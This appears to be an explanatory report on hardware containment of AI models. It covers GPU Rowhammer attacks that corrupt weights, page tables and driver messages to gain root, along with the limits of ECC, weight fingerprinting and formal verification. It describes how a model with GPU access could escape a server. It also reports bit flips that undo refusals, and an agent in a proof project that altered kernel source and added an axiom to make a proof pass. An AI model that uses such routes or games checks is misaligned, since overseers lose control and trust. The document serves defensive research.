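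| Keeping the kernel out of user programs' page tables | Meltdown | Spectre and ordinary cache timing |
| Clearing branch predictions after a virtual machine runs | VMScape | Cache timing, and some leaks between two threads on one core |
| Clearing a GPU's working memory | LeftoverLocals | Timing and competition for shared circuits |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Direct competition for the divided parts of the cache | Leaks through the driver and any circuits that instances still share |
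| Time protection | Timing leaks through caches and predictors that the kernel can divide or clear | Competition between cores for access to main memory |
| Separate machines | Leaks through shared processors, GPUs and memory | Anything the machines reveal over a network, including the timing of messages |

For the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing the counting circuits and the driver's work among the instances, but they did not build this or measure its overhead. Detectors that rely on GPU performance counters would probably miss the leak, because each instance has its own counters. An operator who must keep two copies of a model from communicating should therefore put them on separate GPUs with no link between them, preferably in separate servers.

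## Can memory be changed without permission on a shared accelerator?

Unlike side channels, Rowhammer can change both the weights and the page tables. The MMU cannot block these changes because they come from a fault in the memory chips, and no program writes to the affected memory.

The accelerator's memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row about 30 times a second. Whenever a program accesses a cell, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If this happens many thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip. The program needs permission only for the rows it accesses, so it can change bits in nearby rows that it has no permission to access.

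Yoongu Kim and colleagues first reported the fault in 2014, in DDR3, the PC memory of the time. Memory makers then added circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past these circuits. Bits also tend to flip more easily in newer chips because the cells are smaller and closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that a flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. They measured typical values of around 11,000 in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs.

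### Page tables in the same memory

A bit flip in ordinary data damages only that data, but one in a page table can remove the separation between programs, because the MMU relies on the table to determine which memory each program can access.

A page-table entry might map a program's address to physical page 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the entry contains 1101 and maps the same address to page 13. The MMU finds a valid entry with suitable permissions and allows the access, even if page 13 belongs to another program. If page 13 contains page tables, the program can rewrite them and give itself access to any memory.

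CPUs and GPUs both keep their page tables in the memory that the tables protect. Those tables include the read-only bit that could lock a model's weights, so a flip in that bit would make the weights writable.

### One flipped bit in a model

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers tested four of the card's 384 memory banks, which are independent blocks of rows, and found eight bit flips.

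They then used bit flips to damage another user's model on a GPU that the two users shared by taking turns, with ECC off. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. *GPUBreach* reports that the same five models normally score between 57% and 80%, so the drop left them with almost no accuracy.

One bit can do this much damage because of the way computers store weights. These classifiers used a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. The value of a typical weight is

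± 1.f × 2^(e − 15)

A weight of 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2^(−5), so e is 10, or 01010 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips, e becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2^11, or about 3,277. The model then multiplies by a number 65,536 times too large and passes the result to every later layer. A flip in the last bit of the fraction would change the same weight by only 0.00003.

Damage of this kind is easy to notice because the model stops working. Subtler changes are also possible. *GPUBreach* cites research in which flipped bits made language models comply with requests they had learned to refuse. Training stores this safeguard in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

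### Three attacks on GPU page tables

In May 2026, three research teams presented attacks at the same security conference that used bit flips in GPU page tables to take control of much more than one model. All three teams ran their attacks with error-correcting code (ECC) memory protection turned off.

Hu and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards and found bit flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards, from the 2020 Ampere generation, and on none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The number of flips on cards of the same model ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte of tested memory. On an A6000, an ordinary user's GPU program gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and all of the host's main memory. This took 63 seconds on average, not counting the search for a suitable flip. The researchers demonstrated this access by changing a secret that belonged to another process.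 They did not take over the administrator account, called root on Linux, but access to all of memory is enough to do so.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also tested a cheaper desktop card, the GeForce RTX 3060, and found more than 1,100 bit flips on it. They corrupted a higher level of the page tables than Hu and colleagues did, and gained root access to the host.

Both attacks reached main memory only when the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can access, was off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that computers' firmware settings leave it off by default. Turning it on blocks this route to the host, but the attacker still controls everything in the GPU's own memory.

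The third attack, *GPUBreach*, gained root access with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU correctly limited the GPU to the parts of main memory that it uses to exchange messages with its driver. But the driver runs in the kernel, and it acted on those messages without checking them, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could exploit the driver. The researchers found dozens of places in the driver's code with this weakness. The attack worked across a wide range of driver versions and did not require a second user on the machine.

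*GPUBreach* also describes changes to code in GPU memory, specifically in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Changing a single instruction reduced the accuracy of all five image classifiers to about 0.1%, no better than random guessing, while running times changed by less than 7%. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the change.

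Code pages were writable on the GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested, but making them read-only would not have stopped this attack. A permission belongs to an entry in a page table, so an attacker who controls the page tables can reach the same memory through another entry that allows writes. The attacker could change read-only weights in the same way.

### What ECC repairs and what it misses

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended that customers turn on system-level ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. ECC stores extra bits with each block of data, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. The simplest code with this property keeps four copies of one bit, so that 0000 stands for 0 and 1111 stands for 1. If one flip changes 0000 to 0001, the closest valid pattern is 0000, so the hardware can repair it.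 If two flips change it to 0011, both valid patterns are equally close, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. If three flips change it to 0111, the closest valid pattern is 1111, so the hardware changes the data to 1111 and reports a successful repair.

Real ECC protects larger blocks with fewer extra bits, but the same three cases apply. The earlier attacks caused so few flips that two in one block were unlikely, so ECC stopped them. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused 114,488 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 with ECC off, compared with between 16 and 758 for the four earlier attacks. On an RTX A5000, it caused 377,552.

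Some of that gap may come from differences between cards. The 758 comes from a single A6000, and the worst card in the survey by Hu and colleagues had 4,051 flips per gigabyte. GPUThor still caused 28 times as many.

The researchers sorted the bit flips from four GPU models by how many fell in the same 16-byte block, the size they believe NVIDIA's ECC uses. NVIDIA has not published the details.

| Flips in one block | Four-copy example | What ECC does | Blocks found, with ECC off |
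|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Corrects it | About 187,800 |
| Two | 0011 | Detects it but cannot correct it | 387 |
| Three | 0111 | May change the data further and report a successful repair | 2 |

ECC would therefore have corrected more than 99% of the flips. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other cards gave them no way to turn it on. In four of that card's memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect.

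On this type of GPU, a detected error ends every running program and makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Using a published repair time of 18 minutes, the researchers estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. A crash does not change any weights, but it would also stop a monitor running on the same GPU as the model it monitors.

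The silent error was more serious because it let an ordinary user gain root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Twenty-six of the 94 detected errors could also be exploited because the GPU did not stop work immediately after detecting them, but these gave root access only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days and the final stage less than two minutes. A patient attacker needs only one silent error, but finding one in four of 384 banks is too little data to estimate how common they are.

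| Attack | GPUs with flips | What the attacker controlled | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Some bits of another user's weights | Off | Not involved |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | All GPU and host memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | All GPU and host memory, and the root account | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory and the root account | Off | On |
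| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | All GPU memory and the root account | On, for the A6000 | On for the silent error, off for detected ones |

Cloud companies often leave ECC off. *GPUBreach* reports that two of them rented out these cards with ECC off by default. On GPUs of this kind, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

### Which GPUs are affected, and who can attack them

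All five attacks worked on Ampere GPUs with GDDR6 memory, mostly workstation cards. The largest AI models normally run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor.

None of the five teams reported a flip on an HBM card. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one, the A30, and found no flips. They also found none on several newer Ada cards or on two other Ampere models. Each test covered one gigabyte of the card's memory. They suggest that these cards either have different built-in defences, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome, or are not vulnerable.

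Other evidence suggests that HBM is not immune. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, although those tests used special equipment instead of a GPU. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's 2025 notice suggests that GPUs from Ampere to Blackwell may be affected. The newer HBM3 has ECC inside each chip, but researchers have already bypassed that kind of ECC in the DDR5 memory of ordinary computers.

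Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine a detected error to the program that encountered it, which makes crashes less useful to an attacker. This does not help with silent errors, because the GPU does not detect them.

In all five cases, the attacker needed to run GPU programs, but only with an ordinary user's permissions. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot does not have that access. A coding agent with a command line on a GPU server usually does, and so does a model whose GPU programs an operator installs without checking them. Permission to run new GPU programs is much more dangerous for containment than it looks, because a program that accesses only its own memory pages may still change the page tables.

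### NVIDIA's response

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar told NVIDIA about GPUHammer on 15 January 2025, and NVIDIA published a notice with advice on ECC that July. Hu and colleagues contacted the company before submitting their paper and received the same advice. The GPUBreach team reported its attack on 11 November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google, which the team also informed, paid a $600 bounty.

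NVIDIA learned of GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to wait until 25 August before publishing. NVIDIA issued its notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, told its members that the new guidance has no CVE number, the identifier companies normally use to track a vulnerability. Rowhammer is awkward to track this way because it is a general weakness of memory chips, not a bug in one product. Because the weakness is in the chips, a software update cannot remove it from cards already in use.

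### A flaw in the software that shares GPUs

An attacker does not always need a fault in the memory chips. Many cloud services run each customer's program in a container, which has its own files and settings but shares the host machine's kernel. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container escape and take full control of the host.

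The result was the same as in GPUBreach, but the flaw did not depend on the type of memory, so data-centre GPUs offered no protection. NVIDIA fixed it with an update. Operators who share a GPU server have to account for both hardware and software failures. Software failures are usually easier to exploit and to repair.

### Protecting the page tables

The most direct defence is to keep page tables away from memory that ordinary programs can use. On the cards in these studies, the driver normally put the tables in their own region but could place new ones among user data when that region was full. NVIDIA could make these attacks much harder, without new hardware, by changing the driver so that it never places tables among user data.

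The driver would have to know which rows are physically close together. Hu and colleagues found that row addresses in GDDR6 do not follow the rows' physical order, and that a row could affect others whose addresses were up to 15 positions away. A gap that looks safe by address may therefore be too small. The driver could also place the tables at random, which would make them harder to target but would not guarantee separation.

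*GPUBreach* suggests giving each page-table entry a cryptographic code that the hardware checks before using the entry. If a bit flipped, the entry would no longer match its code and the hardware would reject it. The researchers expect this to stop their attack completely. Unlike ECC, this protection does not depend on how many bits flip, but it needs new hardware. They also recommend that the driver check every message from the GPU before using it. This would protect the host from a GPU that an attacker already controls, though it would not prevent bit flips.

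### Stronger memory

Stronger forms of ECC can repair several bit flips in a block. Server makers have used one, called Chipkill, since the 1990s. It needs more redundant bits and more memory traffic, and nobody has yet measured how much it would slow a GPU.

Preventing the flips would be better than repairing them. The memory industry has a standard for chips that count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before their bits can flip. *GPUHammer* reported in 2025 that no commercial system was known to use this standard. With such chips, the page tables would again depend only on the MMU and the software that fills them in.

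Until then, operators can turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, which together block all of these takeovers of the host except the one that used GPUThor's silent error. GPUThor can still crash the GPU with both turned on. Operators can also watch the GPU's error counts. A burst of corrected errors on a healthy card is a warning sign, and it would probably come before a silent error. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so a monitoring system should react before then.

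### Checking the weights

An operator can compare the weights in GPU memory with the approved release while the model runs. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the original file, and a checker recomputes it from memory at intervals. If the fingerprints differ, the operator can reload the weights. These checks can catch some changes after launch that attestation misses.

The time this takes depends on the hardware. Suppose the CPU reads the weights back over links that carry 50 GB a second in total. A full check of the 140 GB in the earlier example takes

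140 / 50 = 2.8 seconds

so one check a minute would occupy the links for about 5% of the time. A flip could still affect up to a minute of answers. For a sensitive task, the operator could hold back the output until the next check had passed.

The fingerprint has to cover the GPU programs as well, because the attack on cuBLAS left every weight unchanged. The checker must also run somewhere the attacker cannot reach. A checker on the GPU uses the same memory and page tables as the model, and one on the host is unreliable once the attacker has root access. Fingerprints therefore work best against stray or untargeted bit flips, such as those in GPUHammer, and may miss changes made by an attacker who controls the page tables.

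### Sharing less hardware

Giving each customer a separate GPU would have prevented GPUHammer's attack on another user's weights. It would not have stopped GPUBreach or GPUThor from taking over the host, since neither needs a second user. Multi-Instance GPU might help, but *GPUBreach* lists its effect, and that of confidential computing, as unknown.

If a model can run its own GPU programs, an operator should assume that it may gain control of the whole server. The operator should therefore keep the monitor, the logs and the keys for loading new weights on a different machine, connected to the server by a narrow network link. If the model only needs to run inference, the operator can restrict it to a fixed list of approved GPU programs that it cannot add to.

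## Does the barrier fail independently of the model?

An AI system can have learned safeguards in its weights and a hardware barrier around them. The barrier is most valuable when it still works on the occasions when the learned safeguards fail. The two are independent if the barrier's chance of failing is the same whether or not the safeguards have failed:

P(barrier fails | safeguards fail) = P(barrier fails)

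In that case, multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance that both fail together.

### Two layers that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose that each layer fails 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance of a joint failure is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%. Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from causes that defeat both layers at once. Each layer's 1% then consists of 0.1% from shared causes and 0.9% from its own, and the chance of a joint failure is

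0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times higher. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real system.

Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the 0.11% joint failure rate. Fixing every flaw that affects only the barrier would therefore lower the rate only to 0.1%. A cruder barrier that failed 5% of the time, but independently of the model, would lower it to 0.05%.

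In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) would also often prioritise research on a technique that fails for unusual reasons over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In their example, ten protections each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

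They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses. Training on human ratings, for example, was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

- The model becomes too capable for people to judge its work.
- It learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Further training on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely.
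- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training methods, not containment. Only the first condition on their list clearly matters for a read-only page, because a very capable model may find flaws in the software that sets the permissions. The other four concern what a model learned, which the MMU does not check. However, developers may find some containment designs too expensive to use, a weakness that training on human ratings avoids.

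### The case for independence

Nobody can persuade an MMU. A prompt that talks a model out of a refusal has no effect on a permission bit.

Training a model doesn't change the memory management unit. Further training for an unrelated purpose can weaken a learned safeguard, but the retrained model runs on the same circuits under the same rules. Engineers can test those circuits before they know which model will use them.

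The MMU also has a specification that engineers can check it against. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, has adopted a formal model of how a processor core behaves, including its page-table lookups and privilege levels. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used this formal model in a proof about an operating system and found one bug in the model, so specifications need checking too. A learned safeguard has no exact specification to check it against, because nobody can define precisely which prompts an AI model should refuse.

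### Causes that could defeat both layers

The kernel, the drivers and the hypervisor determine what the MMU enforces, and AI models now write much of this kind of code. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes how one researcher directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced a compiler, a small multitasking system and the entire circuit description of a processor, whose design went to a chip manufacturer.

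Suppose one model writes the driver that locks the weights, reviews it, and then runs behind it. A single defect in the model could then weaken its refusals, put a bug in the driver and make the review miss the bug. This could happen without any intent by the model, because any programmer, human or AI, tends to overlook the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it.

Models can also find flaws in code that people wrote. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that in all 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no planted weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers these tests.

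This ability makes a barrier's ordinary failure rate misleading. Most programs never try to get past a page permission, so years without a breach are weak evidence that the barrier would stop a program that does try. If a model's safeguards fail in a way that leads it to look for a way out, the model will attack the barrier just when no other protection is left. The barrier is then more likely to fail, even if it shares no defect with the safeguards. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt independence, because it applies even to an ordinary MMU running code that no AI has touched.

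People can also cause the barrier and the model to fail together. An administrator can clear a read-only bit, and a model that misleads its users may also mislead the administrator into doing so. A hardware lock that lasts until the next restart reduces this risk, since nobody can lift it during a conversation with the model. A company in a hurry may also cut short both the safety training and the review of access rules.

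One hardware flaw can affect a whole fleet, because a data centre may have thousands of identical GPUs. Different products can also share a flaw. The weakness that GPUThor exploited is in the memory chips of several products. A monitor running on a second card of the same type is exposed to the same flaw as the model it watches. Running the monitor on another manufacturer's hardware would help, though the operator would have to support two systems.

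### What the seL4 proofs establish

The main reply to these worries is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. If the specification is right and the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds no matter who wrote the code or how capable the attacker is.

The best-known example is seL4, the small kernel that researchers used for time protection. Its developers completed the first main proof in 2009. According to the seL4 project, the proofs now establish several things, though not on every type of processor:

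- The C code does exactly what the specification describes and nothing more.
- The machine code matches the C code, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine the proof.
- An application cannot violate the integrity or confidentiality of other applications' data, or interfere with their access to resources.

Suppose that a loader is allowed to write to the weights and the inference program is only allowed to read them. The integrity theorem guarantees that no series of requests from the inference program can make the kernel change the weights, but only if the system's designer set up the permissions correctly. If the inference program also has write access to the loader, it can change the weights through the loader without breaking any rule. For some configurations, seL4 also has a verified program that reads a list of permissions at start-up and sets up the system to match.

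The seL4 developers report no functional errors in the 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. They have found defects in parts without a proof, including the multicore version, the start-up code and their assumptions about hardware. Researchers used about six processor-years to look for cases where CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, produced wrong code. In its verified middle stages, they found none of the bugs that had turned up in every other compiler they tested. These results are stronger evidence than the failed attacks Anderson criticised, because the proofs also cover inputs that nobody tried.

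### What the proofs assume about hardware

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. Several of them are doubtful on a server that runs a large model.

| Assumption | Consequence for an AI server |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | Rowhammer violates this |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave | A GPU is such a device |
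| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | People have reviewed this code by hand, but an error could undermine everything that runs later |
| The kernel manages the caches and recent address translations correctly | An outdated translation could allow writes to a page that the kernel has since made read-only |
| The formal model includes every channel through which information can leak | Timing channels are missing from it, which affects confidentiality but not integrity |

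The assumption about devices leaves the largest gap for AI. The seL4 developers state that the kernel's proof holds only if drivers for devices with direct memory access have their own proof. NVIDIA's driver has no such proof, and the GPUBreach attack exploited that driver even with the IOMMU enabled.

Researchers are still extending the proofs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) covers work on time protection and on the gap between the kernel's proof and proofs about the programs that run on it.

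### From the program down to the processor

Kumar (2019) has shown how to remove some of the assumptions about hardware. *Verification / Security / Containment* presents a small verified "box" for an AI that answers questions. The AI receives a number n, the product of two primes, and has to find the primes. The box handles each answer as follows.

1. It checks that the answer consists of two numbers. If not, it shows an error message and gives no reward.
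2. It chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to show the answer or erase it.
3. If it shows the answer, the AI receives no reward.
4. If it erases the answer, it multiplies the two numbers and rewards the AI if the result is n.

The AI is never rewarded for an answer that somebody reads, so the reward gives it no incentive to influence the reader. The format check also leaves little room for a hidden message. The final theorem covers the box's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

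This proof still assumed that the processor executed the machine code correctly. A second project therefore ran a verified compiler on Silver, a simple processor with its own correctness proof. The combined proof extends down to the circuit description. Kumar lists three things that people still had to trust: the tools that turn the description into a working circuit, the external memory (where Rowhammer acts), and the formal requirements.

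Kumar concludes that engineers can verify complex systems if the hardware is correct and the system is "well-specified". A language model is not well-specified, and Kumar leaves the verification of learned systems as an open question. Verification works for the box because its function is simple. Kumar sees containment as useful for experiments and as a fallback, not a complete solution to controlling AI.

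### A verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has since brought this kind of proof to ordinary servers. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small program inside the company's hypervisor that controls all access to customers' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor cannot reach a customer's memory directly and must send requests to this program. AWS runs it on all servers with its Graviton5 processor.

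Splitting the hypervisor this way keeps the proof manageable. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had already divided Linux's standard hypervisor into a small core and a set of untrusted services, which let them prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. Such a core can be small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement.

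The AWS proof shows that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private data, and that this data stays hidden except where the rules permit disclosure. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say the models and proofs total about 330,000 lines. Amazon's article *Isabelle/HOL*, named after the proof software, reports that an ordinary laptop could check a proof of a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

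The main advance over seL4 is that verified isolation now runs in a large commercial cloud, underneath customers' existing software. The proof covers creating, running and shutting down virtual machines. Chong and colleagues say it does not yet cover managing PCI devices. GPUs normally connect to a server as PCI devices, so this is the same gap as in seL4. Saidi adds that the proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

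### When AI models write the proofs

The main objection to formal verification used to be the amount of work it took. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original seL4 proof at about 20 person-years and CompCert at about three. Few companies would do that much work to verify a GPU driver, and any change to the code can require new proof work.

AI agents have sharply reduced the effort needed to verify a kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used them to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel from MIT with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The agents wrote most of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines for each line of the kernel. A small proof checker verifies the proof, so no person has to read it.

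The proof covers much that seL4's proofs assume, such as the start-up code, the assembly code and the handling of address translations. It also covers several processor cores running at once and a disk controller that accesses memory directly. One theorem is especially relevant to containment because it applies to any user program, including one a malicious model might write.

1. A program starts in user mode, and the only memory it can change is on the pages that its page table opens to it. None of these pages belongs to the kernel.
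2. The proof considers every instruction that the processor could execute next.
3. Each instruction either leaves these conditions in place or passes control to the kernel at a fixed entry point.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next instruction, so no program of any length can corrupt the kernel.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 along the way, some of which could crash it. They have not proved that data can't leak from one program to another. They were also heavily involved, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The comparison with seL4 is therefore rough, but these differences are too small to explain a drop from decades of work to months.

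The project also tested whether a check can hold when an AI does not stick to its task. An agent could not prove a claim about how the kernel allocates files, because the kernel had a bug. On one attempt the agent changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would work, and on another it added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source code. They caught the second through an automatic list of all the axioms behind the final theorem.

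In both cases, the protection worked because it did not depend on the agent's judgement. Proof checking can therefore remove one of the shared causes described earlier. If a model with hidden faults must supply a proof with each driver it writes, the checker will reject any driver that does not meet its specification.

The specification then becomes the weak point. Hickey stresses that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that a person has to decide whether that statement is what they wanted. If the same model writes the driver, the specification and the summary people read, one fault can still affect all three. In Hickey's method, agents restate each specification in simpler terms and prove that the simpler version follows from the original, so reviewers can read a statement that is never stronger than what the agents proved.

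Proof checking of hardware is also far from complete, even in Hickey's own chip. In the design submitted on 10 August, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from descriptions that the proof checker had covered, and agents wrote the other 614 directly. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so other people may not get the same results with the same tools.

### Can a sandbox hold against a very capable model?

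Researchers disagree about whether any of this would be enough. Those who think strong sandboxing is feasible point out that the sandbox has a much simpler job than the model inside it, because it only has to enforce a short list of rules. A proof that it enforces them does not weaken as the model becomes more capable. Designers can also remove clocks, network access and sources of randomness, giving the model fewer ways to learn about its surroundings or send signals. Proofs have become easier to produce since 2019, which makes all of this more realistic, and defenders can use AI to find flaws as well.

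The sceptics expect a capable enough system to find a flaw in the barrier that its designers did not consider. Even a proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider essential, applies only to a model of the machine. Rowhammer became public five years after the first seL4 proof, and Meltdown and Spectre four years after that. All three involved hardware behaviour that the formal models had left out, so they contradicted no theorem. A very capable AI might discover the next such effect before people do.

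A second sceptical argument is that competing companies will tend to open the sandbox to get more useful work out of the model. A sealed system that only proves theorems needs to know very little about the world, but one that designs medicines needs far more information, and one that runs a business needs contact with people. Even a perfect memory barrier would not prevent harm through the outputs these companies permit. This argument is convincing for general-purpose agents, but it doesn't show that the barrier itself would break.

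So far, the evidence supports the optimists on verified code and the sceptics on hardware. The flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in ordinary sandboxing products are weak evidence against verified systems, which rely on a different kind of assurance. The flaws that have affected verified systems were in unverified code or in the assumptions behind the verification. For an AI server, the dispute is therefore about whether engineers can list every assumption, including those about the GPU.

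Long-running tests on verified systems could help to settle this. Testers would give successive generations of models the source code, the proofs and the real hardware, and record whether each breach involved proved code, unproved code or an assumption. The sceptics' view would gain support if stronger models kept finding new kinds of hardware flaw, and the optimists' view would if the models stopped finding them even as they improved. A single breach would show that the machine's barrier can fail, while each failed attempt would add only a little evidence that it holds. The verified system would also need to include a GPU and its driver, since we would otherwise learn little about the machines that run large models.

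Researchers could also measure independence directly by running the same tasks in an isolated laboratory with two versions of a model, one with its learned safeguards intact and one without them, and counting how often each gets past the barrier. Similar rates would support independence. In the worked example with shared causes, the barrier fails about 11% of the time when the safeguards have failed and about 0.9% of the time when they have held, so even a modest test could detect a dependence of that size.
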